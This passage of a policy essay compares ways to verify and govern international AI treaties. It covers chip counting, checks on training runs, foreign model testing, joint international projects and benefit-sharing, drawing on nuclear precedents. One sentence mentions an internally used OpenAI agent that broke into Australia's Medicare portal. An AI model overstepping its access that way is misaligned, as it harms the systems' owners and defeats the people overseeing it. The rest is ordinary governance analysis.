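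| Checking computation | Whether chips are training a model, and on what scale | Engineers on site, later devices fitted to chips | Code, training data and weights | Mostly at the research stage |
| Testing models | Answers to test questions, sometimes the model's written reasoning | Government institutes, private testers | Few, if the developer keeps the weights | In regular use |
| Resident evaluators | Unreleased models, training plans, incident records | Staff of an agency or testing organisation | Most of a developer's research | Familiar in arms control, new in AI |
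| Interviews and whistleblowers | Research that leaves no trace on chips | Agency staff | Whatever employees know | Old, but dependent on legal protection |

### Finding and counting chips

Under the MIRI draft, governments would report where their AI chips are, and officials would compare those reports with sales records, electricity use, public information and intelligence findings. Scher and colleagues expect new chips to be easier to track than existing ones because so few companies make them. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach the company's servers.

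Inspectors could check a declaration without examining every chip. If an owner declares 100,000 chips in a data centre but has secretly moved a fraction d of them elsewhere, inspectors who check n chips at random have a 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ chance of finding at least one missing. Suppose the owner moved 1,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. Then 1.6% would be missing, and inspectors would need to check 186 chips for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the owner moved only 160, reaching the cap would take about ten weeks, and inspectors would need to check about 1,870 chips for the same chance.

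A low cap is therefore harder to enforce than a high one. A hidden cluster of 160 H100s draws roughly as much power as a large supermarket, so electricity records would probably not reveal it. A developer would need 16,000 chips and more than 20 megawatts to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same ten weeks.

Random checks also miss undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA made a similar mistake with nuclear material by concentrating on declared sites in its early system, and that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments responded with Additional Protocols, agreements that make it much easier for inspectors to follow up suspicions at undeclared sites. The American protocol provides for such visits, but China's and Russia's do not.

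Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of any type of nuclear verification. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because he counts at most a few serious attempts to cheat those versions.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors cannot tell from the number of chips in a data centre whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while much smaller groups of chips can answer customers' questions. Inspectors could therefore measure or restrict the connections between groups of machines.

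But this works less well for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of that stage consists of running the model, which looks like ordinary use from outside. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and later replace some visits with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

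Baker relies on a more exact method that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was training, and the developer would later hand over a record of the whole run. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints with the record, then repeat small parts of the training to check that the results matched. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted and that released only a verdict, so the inspectors would never read the code.

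Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres. The method still needs a good deal of engineering. In 2025 he and several colleagues published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, some using chips or attached devices and others relying on people. They concluded that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

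### Foreign testing of American models

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models before release, under voluntary arrangements with the developers. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, covering skills in biology, hacking and software development. In 2025 OpenAI let the British testers use a version of a model without its usual refusals and read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

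The testing of American models by Britain's AI Security Institute is the nearest existing example of a non-frontier state inspecting a leading state's AI, since Britain has no frontier developer of the first rank. The testing exposes little, because the testers can send their questions remotely while the developer keeps the weights. But British law gives the institute no right to demand a model, so companies decide what to share and for how long. Britain is also a close ally of the United States, and Brazil or Indonesia could not count on the same access. The European Commission's power to examine models sold in Europe has a firmer legal basis.

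Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes those models easier to test. Any government can download them without asking permission, as American government testers did with DeepSeek's in 2025. But governments can do this only after release, when it is too late to prevent other people from copying the model.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. A treaty could require the developer to register a fingerprint of that version, so that inspectors could later check that customers were using it. A rule that required tests only before public release would leave a bigger gap, because it would miss models used only inside the company, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

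### Resident evaluators, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors would have to work inside the laboratory to see internal models. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Each side could keep up to thirty people at the other's factory for thirteen years to check what left through the gates.

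Evaluators at an AI laboratory would have to see much more than nuclear inspectors do, because a forbidden model could be sent out over a network. They would want to know which models staff were using, what the next training run would involve and what had gone wrong in recent tests. Some frontier developers have pledged to host outside evaluators, but a foreign government would want a say in who the evaluators were and what they could report.

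Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers mainly to enforce their proposed ban on research, since chip inspections would largely miss violations. The nuclear precedents for these methods are mixed. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz, but many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors in private that winter.

An engineer at OpenAI or DeepSeek who spoke to foreign inspectors might be breaking a contract, or committing a crime if the work were classified. A treaty would have to oblige each country to protect such people. American officials would probably doubt China's promise to do so, so they would be reluctant to rely on interviews as evidence.

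### Trade secrets, espionage and military work

Nuclear operators also have secrets, which American rules for IAEA visits help protect. The government keeps classified information out of the forms it sends to the agency, and officials decide case by case how to share commercial information securely. The agency announces its inspectors' names in advance, and NRC staff attend each inspection. Similar rules would suit chip counts and remote tests, which expose little of a developer's research.

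Confidentiality rules would protect a developer less well once inspectors examined the training itself. An enrichment plant is difficult to copy even with good drawings, but a new method that halves the cost of training might fit into a few sentences that an inspector could remember. The weights of a finished model are even more valuable, and one careless or dishonest visitor could leak them. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan.

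Baker replies that states managed comparable worries in the nuclear case. If engineers develop secure ways to inspect chips without revealing what is on them, the remaining worry is having foreigners near sensitive equipment, which governments have accepted before. This argument is persuasive for data centres, but only once the tools exist. It is less persuasive for resident evaluators, who are useful because they see the research itself.

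Governments also worry about spies among the inspectors. The fear is reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence. A list of data centres could also help a rival choose targets, particularly under the mutual sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Baker points out, however, that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring their locations would reveal little, but plans of their power and cooling systems would help a saboteur.

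The hardest objection to outside inspection concerns military use. In 1967 the American government could leave out six reactors and still offer more than 80 for inspection, because bomb production took place at separate sites. AI developers sell to both the armed forces and the public, and may serve both with the same model. If Washington excluded every facility with direct national security significance, as it does under its agreement with the IAEA, it could exclude most of the leading laboratories.

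A narrower exemption might let inspectors count the chips at a military site without checking what the chips compute. Whether this is safe depends on the compute cap. About 31 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so almost any military cluster whose computations go unchecked could break the limit in the MIRI draft. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, an exempt site would need about 31,000 H100s to reach the limit in a year. Governments that want to keep some military computing private would therefore have to accept a looser cap or let foreign inspectors see more than they would like.

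### What partial inspection could establish

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states that covers only the material in the facilities it selected. Inspectors who visited a few American and Chinese data centres would likewise be unable to rule out a secret training run somewhere else.

Inspectors could still check particular promises. They could confirm that a country's biggest data centres held the chips it had declared, that the model on sale was the one testers had examined, and that a developer had reported the incidents recorded in its own logs. Very large training runs usually need very large data centres, so visits to a few dozen sites might cover most frontier work. Such visits would do much less to enforce a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

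Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose powers can grow quickly if governments become more worried. Nuclear inspection also began with a narrow scope, covering research reactors before it covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Similarly, the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) lists ten facilities under the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers for 2022, the same number as in 2024. The NPT's 2010 review conference called for wider inspection of these states, but only as far as the IAEA's resources allowed. In 2025 the non-aligned countries were still asking them to accept full safeguards.

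An AI treaty could set a minimum number of visits to each leading state every year and pay for them from the inspecting agency's regular budget. The IAEA depends partly on voluntary contributions from a few rich countries, including nuclear-weapon states, and some members of its board have complained that this threatens its independence. The complaint would be stronger if the United States or China could decide each year whether to pay for inspections of OpenAI or DeepSeek.

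## Placing frontier AI under joint international ownership

Several proposals would have one international body do all frontier AI training, so that no government or company ran a frontier project of its own. This would make inspectors' work easier, because any large training run elsewhere would break the treaty. The United States made the same argument about nuclear plants in 1946, when it offered to hand its own to an international authority. Of the duties proposed for the leading AI states, this one comes closest to nuclear disarmament, because they would give up their separate projects instead of accepting rules for them.

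### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 expert advisers to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that inspection alone could not keep nuclear material out of weapons. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. That included the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

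Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Two of his changes were to leave mining and refining to private industry and to remove the Security Council veto over the punishment of violators (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

Moscow objected most to the order of the steps in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946). The authority would first survey every country's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and tell the authority everything about how to make them only once a full system of control and punishment was working. Until then, the United States offered to release information in stages, beginning with what other governments needed to understand the proposal.

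Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. The plan required it to give up both advantages first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan, having given up very little. The same information could have helped American bombers find Soviet nuclear sites. Soviet officials also expected the United States to control the authority, since it and its allies dominated the UN.

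Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and punish their own violators, while the permanent members of the Security Council kept their veto. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have taken all the initial risk. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further, because Moscow could veto them in the Security Council.

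A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had in August 1945 launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. By mid-1946 American officials, too, were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial measures, like those of the much weaker IAEA after 1957, may be far more feasible for AI than a monopoly. The suggestion is plausible, but it rests on one attempt, made as the Cold War was beginning.

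### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the AI institution most like the Atomic Development Authority. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as in Miotti's treaty. Cloud-computing companies would block these runs, and members would refuse to sell advanced chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

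The consortium would work in one heavily guarded facility in a neutral country. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. The facility's computers would not be connected to the internet, and researchers would accept background checks and a ban on similar work after they left. They would first try to build models that were about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and would build more capable models only if they succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far that such designs work.

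Frontier developers would lose their main business because they would have to stop training general models above the cap. They could still make narrow systems for uses such as medical imaging or fraud detection, but the proposal includes no compensation for them.

Member countries would first receive scientific results, perhaps including new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share. If the consortium later judged its general-purpose systems safe, members would also share the wealth those systems created. Any country could join, but only selected researchers would do the most sensitive work, so most members would depend on what the consortium chose to release. Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how to persuade the leading states to agree, and they give no voting rules for members.

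### A laboratory on the model of CERN

Some proposals borrow from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member governments fund and run it together, and it publishes its results. Others are free to do particle physics, but CERN's main accelerator is so expensive that nobody has built a rival.

Ho and colleagues compare their proposed AI Safety Project to CERN. The project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models, so that they could study how to make AI safe. Developers would keep their models and might refuse to give the researchers access. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

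Ho and colleagues also describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. The Collaborative would have to avoid spreading models that could also do harm, and many of the countries it aimed to help lack the infrastructure and training to use advanced AI.

The leading states would give up very little under either scheme, since their own developers would carry on as before. A CERN-like laboratory could replace those developers only if governments outspent the richest companies or stopped them from competing. If the laboratory worked on dangerous models, it would also have to abandon CERN's practice of publishing everything.

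### A consortium with shareholders

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, prefers a different precedent. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network. Members invested in the network and paid to use it, and in return received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Private companies built the satellites under contract, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the network.

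The United States could have built the network alone. It wanted a success to set against Soviet achievements in space, and it wanted to reach poorer countries, which the telephone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. It started with about 60% of the votes, although important decisions also needed some allied support. To get agreement quickly, it promised to renegotiate later, and the 1973 terms capped its vote at 40%.

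The United States might share control of AI for similar reasons, such as to secure supplies of Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. But Intelsat is a weaker precedent for giving up existing systems, because its members built a new network and didn't have to close any old ones. Their armed forces also kept their own satellite systems.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, offered as work in progress. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules. Other governments and companies could buy the rest, but companies would have no votes.

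The project would own the models and contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. It might pay for training runs three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, to stay well ahead of any competitor. Members would need its approval for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Half the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding states.

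Non-members that also stayed below this limit would receive cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept that. China would have little reason to consider the plan an equal exchange, since it would be asked to stop building frontier AI alone while the United States controlled most decisions at the only project allowed to continue.

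| Design | Who owns the models | Where the computers are | Existing companies | What outside states gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The consortium | One neutral site, or a few linked laboratories | Stop frontier work, keep narrow systems | Any state may join and share the benefits |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Developers keep theirs | A shared laboratory, alongside company sites | Continue, and may lend models | Safety research |
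| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The project | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Build models under contract | Restricted access and some equity, if they hold back |

### Who hands over first

All the exclusive designs have a dangerous period before the joint project is running. If American developers closed their projects and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead within months. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, the United States and a small group of other countries would face this risk from the start, because they would impose national bans that later became a treaty. Governments could transfer their projects simultaneously, in phases or through escrow, in which a third party holds what each side gives up.

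In a simultaneous transfer, everyone stops on the same day. But each side would need inspectors in place beforehand to confirm that the other had stopped, so both would have to reveal where their computers were before either had given anything up. The leader would also lose more than the others, as it would under a freeze and as the United States would have under Gromyko's deadline in 1946.

A phased transfer limits what either side can lose at each step, provided both give up the same share of their holdings. Suppose the United States had 100 units of frontier computing power and China had 20. If each handed over 10 units per round, China would have nothing left after two rounds, while the United States would still have 80. If each handed over a tenth of its original holding per round, the ratio would stay at five to one, and after nine rounds they would have 10 units and 2. By then a state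 that cheated could keep only a tenth of what it started with. The order of disclosure would need the same care, since in 1946 the weaker side was asked to reveal its secrets first.

Phasing the handover works less well for models, because a developer could secretly keep a copy of the weights. Governments would do better to measure progress by the chips handed over, because an old copy loses value if the developer can't train a successor.

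Escrow would suit the existing models better. None of these proposals uses it for the handover, but Forethought suggests a method that governments could adapt. The project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder one part, and at least two-thirds of the founders (six out of nine, for example) would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. The United States and China could lock up their weights the same way during a transfer, with key-holders both trusted, and recover them if the other side broke the agreement. The side that went first would then be less exposed, and it would give up less because it could return to its old position if the treaty failed. Escrow does not address hidden copies either.

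A sensible transition would probably combine a simultaneous halt to new frontier training, escrow for existing models, and a proportional transfer of chips once the joint project could use them. Even this would require intrusive inspections at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe think that in the 1940s any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Moscow an existential threat. Much of the work on checking chips without revealing what they compute is meant to avoid that problem.

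### Whether one project would have too much power

A body with the world's only frontier AI might become more powerful than the governments that created it, and whoever controlled it could use that power against everyone else. Forethought lists this among its main doubts about an international project. Under its plan, major decisions such as when to deploy a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The rules would also prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Forethought expects democracies to insist on such checks because each would fear being dominated by the others.

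How far joint ownership would disperse power depends on the alternative. If the United States would otherwise build superintelligence in a single government project, sharing control with eight allies would disperse power somewhat. If several companies would otherwise compete under the laws of different countries, merging them would remove rivals that might expose or resist an abuse of power. Governments could also spread ownership without a merger by letting foreign investors buy shares in several regulated companies, although small shareholders would have little control over any of them.

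### Safety research without rivals

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. If a single project relied on a mistaken method, it would have no competitor to show that a better one worked. They suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would make it harder to secure.

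Their other reply is that competition gives an advantage to developers who skip safety measures, which take time and can make a system less capable. A monopoly could wait, and Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. The two arguments concern different kinds of competition, so governments could end the race to build the strongest model and still have separate teams compete to find its flaws. MAGIC's secrecy would make that harder, because even researchers in member countries would see its work only after vetting.

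### Seizure by the host

Baruch wanted to make seizing one of the authority's plants an international crime. He estimated that a country that took one could build a bomb in twelve months, or perhaps much less with secret preparation, compared with several years from scratch. Other countries would therefore have some time to respond, whereas a state that seized an AI project might have a finished model the same day.

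International supervision has not always deterred host countries from misusing nuclear material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq secretly began trying to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, but the Gulf War interrupted the attempt. If a small host such as Singapore stole a model, it would struggle to keep it from the great powers, but it would also struggle to protect the facility from them.

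Forethought addresses the danger more directly, because its plan puts half the computers in the most powerful member state. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the United States could not unlock stored weights without five other founders. These safeguards would work best while a model was in storage. The project would have to decrypt the model to run it, and American forces could then seize a working copy in an American data centre. They might also disconnect the kill switches, unless engineers had designed the chips to stop whenever they lost contact with the other founders.

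Spreading the computers gives the other founders some protection if these devices fail. If the United States took over its half, the others would still have the rest, much as the experts of 1946 wanted each region to keep some plants. They would also need a usable copy of the model, which the eight of them could unlock without American consent under the split-key system.

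## Guaranteed access to AI for states that abstain

Few countries would own much of a joint AI project, and most would care more about using what it built. A country that promised not to develop frontier AI could ask for guaranteed access to other countries' systems in return. Article IV of the NPT, on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, is a precedent. The IAEA has since helped many countries with medicine and farming, but the governments that export reactors and fuel have decided among themselves who may buy the most sensitive equipment.

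### How Article IV worked

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme trains staff and supplies equipment, for example for cancer treatment and crop breeding. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly European states that submits joint papers to NPT conferences, says 146 countries have taken part, including 35 of the world's least developed. Each gets fairly little. The target for the programme's main fund was €96 million in 2024, or about €660,000 for each of the 146 countries if divided equally. Contributions are voluntary, and the IAEA reports that 111 of its 177 members paid their full share that year, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing.

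Funding for inspections is more secure because it comes mainly from the regular budget, which members must pay into. The IAEA collected €423 million this way in 2024, while voluntary cash contributions fell by 11%. Inspections take about two-fifths of the regular budget. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) overstates this share as most of the budget, but it is right to complain that technical cooperation depends on donors.

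Exporters began to restrict sales after May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* notes that the test gave further impetus to controls on nuclear material. Seven exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They published common rules in 1978, and in 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Most buyers had no say in these rules. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India from the inspection requirement, although India had still not joined the treaty. The exemption gave countries that had complied with the NPT for decades reason to question what they had gained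 by joining.

The longest-running dispute is over enrichment. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes most of the effort needed to reach bomb grade.

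The American analysts Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni argued in 2025 that Article IV gives no right to make nuclear fuel because it does not mention enrichment. *Enrichment under the NPT, JCPOA, and UNSR2231*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, argues instead that states may do whatever the treaty does not forbid. The negotiators adopted neither a ban on making fuel, which Britain and Sweden had suggested, nor an explicit right to the whole fuel cycle. That record gives Iran the better legal case for enriching under inspection, but no government has to sell it centrifuges.

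Iran had enriched uranium to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Its UN mission says the NPT sets no limit on the level of enrichment as long as the IAEA supervises the work (Gokmen, *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026). After more strikes in 2026, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the authorities in November to study leaving the NPT (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire en Iran*, 2026).

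Some countries want their own enrichment plants because suppliers have let customers down before. The United States had a long-term contract to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but stopped after Congress tightened its export law in 1978, and France took over a few years later. The IAEA created a fuel bank to reassure such countries. It opened a store in Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large reactor. A member can buy from it at market prices if politics has interrupted its supply, it cannot buy fuel elsewhere and it has no unresolved problems with inspectors. Members do not have to renounce enrichment, because several developing countries had worried that the bank would weaken their rights under Article IV. Donors gave $150 million to set it up, and no government has publicly drawn on it. The bank does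 little for a country that wants to master the technology itself.

### Four kinds of access to AI

An AI treaty would have to define access more precisely than Article IV of the NPT does. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares several ways to share the benefits of AI, including money transfers. Four of them would give countries the technology itself or the means to use it.

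The simplest form of access is through an interface. People send requests to a model on the supplier's computers, either in an app or through an API, which lets other software use the model. They need no research programme, and the supplier can block dangerous requests. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a million tokens in and a million out, cost $18 a month in early 2025. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Giving a million people this much use for a year would have cost $216 million at list prices, about twice the IAEA's target for technical cooperation. The price of a given capability has fallen quickly since, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access when Dennis and colleagues wrote.

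A country that receives the model's weights can adapt the model to local languages, run it without an internet connection and keep its data within its borders. The supplier can copy the weights for almost nothing, but it gives up trade secrets and probably future sales. It also cannot take the weights back, and the recipient could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Chips and data centres are the most flexible form of access, because their owner can train, adapt or run any model on them. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, excluding buildings and electricity. They could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the training cap in the MIRI draft, in about eleven days. The recipient's data centres would therefore need inspections, as enrichment plants do. The supplier could instead lend computing power over the internet, check roughly what customers were running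 and withdraw the service if they broke the rules.

Training people is the safest kind of access and among the cheapest, but it takes years and many graduates emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that in 2022 only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed in the country.

| Kind of access | Usefulness to the recipient | Risk of spreading dangerous capability | Main cost to the supplier |
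|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Highest for most countries | Low while the supplier monitors use | Computing power for every user |
| Chips and data centres | Second, but highest for countries with an AI industry | High without inspection | Purchase price, and chips its own developers go without |
| Model weights | Third, since the recipient also needs chips | Highest for frontier models | Trade secrets and lost sales |
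| Training people | Lowest alone, but the others depend on it | Lowest | Teachers, scholarships and research grants |

These rankings are rough and depend on the country. India could use a large shipment of chips immediately, while a country with frequent power cuts might gain more from cables and a reliable grid. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications in fields such as health and farming, which carry little risk. They also warn that sharing could ease or intensify the race between leading developers. A government that expects to share the benefits has less to lose by falling behind, but one that receives the technology itself may decide it can catch up.

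### Chips for Peace

Dennis and colleagues suggest making access conditional on joining safety agreements. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out such an offer. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a group whose members commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep chips, cloud computing and dangerous models away from outsiders who could undermine the first two commitments. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of the rules.

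The states that gained most from AI would have to contribute, and countries in the Global South would be the main beneficiaries. Each recipient could choose from options including subsidised models, help adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when the group drafts these promises, partly because some people in the Global South feel that programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier hardware and software. This would be a serious threat because the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

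On paper this improves on Article IV, since sharing would be an obligation and recipients would help define it. But the penalty would fall mainly on recipients. The group could cut off Kenya's chip supply if Kenya broke the safety rules, whereas if the United States stopped contributing, Kenya could only complain or leave, and if it left it would lose whatever access it still had.

O'Keefe also worries that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had been given. That is a good reason for suppliers to prefer interfaces and remote computing, which they can withdraw. Recipients have the same reason to prefer chips and weights. They would also give up more under a treaty modelled on the NPT than under O'Keefe's proposal, which would let members develop frontier AI if they met the safety standards.

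### Whether access should be a reward

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes two reasons for sharing the benefits of AI. One is that everyone bears some of the risk, so everyone should receive some of the benefit. The other is that sharing can be part of an exchange, as when countries receive something in return for the genetic resources they supply under the Nagoya Protocol. Chips for Peace relies mainly on the second reason.

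In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), two Google DeepMind researchers writing in a personal capacity, make the broader moral claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. They argue that technology may be needed to meet basic rights such as health, and that sharing it can do great good with relatively little sacrifice. They add that it is unfair that people's chances in life depend largely on where they are born, that inventors build on knowledge people everywhere have accumulated, and that the rules of the world economy have favoured rich countries.

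Each argument has gaps. The argument from basic rights, for example, stops applying once people's basic needs are met. Inventors could also object that they took the risks and paid the costs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve a larger share and reject only a claim to all the benefit. They leave open how much each person is owed and which institutions should deliver it.

If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, the leading states could not fairly withhold every benefit of AI from countries that refused to sign. A patient in a non-member state would still have a claim to a medicine designed with AI. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow for the risks a technology creates, so a supplier could still refuse to export large clusters of chips. A treaty could make the same distinction by offering health and education tools to everyone, and reserved computing power or the most capable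 safe models only to members.

Their standard is also stricter than Article IV's, because they count only benefits that people can actually obtain. A right to buy a service would not meet it if people could not afford the service or lacked the electricity to use it. A treaty could measure this by counting the clinics and schools that use the systems.

### What countries can already get without a treaty

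Most governments can already buy AI without promising to abstain from building it, but American policy on chips has changed often. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Biden administration rule that put countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, remained barred. Most others faced limits. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* notes that these included NATO members such as Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect.

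In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models, security tools and applications. Companies propose the packages, and the government can help buyers finance them. The government also negotiates large chip sales individually. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to companies backed by the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, subject to security conditions. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

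These sales serve some of the same purposes as a non-proliferation treaty. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised the US government to promote useful AI applications abroad so that countries would want less frontier computing power of their own (CNAS, 2025). It also wanted safeguards on data centres in the Gulf to preserve the American lead. A country that accepted this arrangement would give up some independence without a treaty setting out what it was owed in return.

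China's offer puts more weight on training and cooperation. In 2023 it made shared benefits a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2024 it published a capacity-building plan that promised ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many strong models. These may matter more to foreign developers than the official programmes, because anyone with enough computing power can run them without Beijing's permission.

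| Offer | What a country gets | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|
| American packages and chip licences | Advanced hardware with models and support | Control over licences, updates and replacement parts |
| China's capacity-building plan | Courses and technical cooperation | Control over places and funding |
| Published Chinese models | A copy the country can adapt and keep | Control over future versions |

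### Whether open models weaken the offer

Free models make a promise of ordinary access less valuable. Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that the best open models were fairly close to the best closed ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT was also available in all but seven UN member states. The leading states would have to offer something better, such as lower prices, more capable models or a guarantee that the service would continue.

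Computing power would remain a strong inducement, because a country that downloads an open model still needs chips to run it. The gap between open and closed models could also widen if companies stopped publishing their best work. A treaty might itself widen the gap by banning the release of dangerous models or by capping training at a level that prevented better open models.

The leading states would then be taking away something other countries had received for free and offering part of it back with conditions. Dennis and colleagues describe this as coercion, in which powerful states restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through markets, then ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. A treaty would be easier to defend if it left existing open models alone and restricted only new ones that testers found dangerous.

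The 2008 exemption for India points to another weakness of guaranteed access. If the United States sells chips to countries outside a treaty on the same terms as to members, access gives those countries no reason to join. Members would need the leading states to promise not to give outsiders better terms, which would limit Washington's freedom to use chip sales in other negotiations.

### Access that a supplier can switch off

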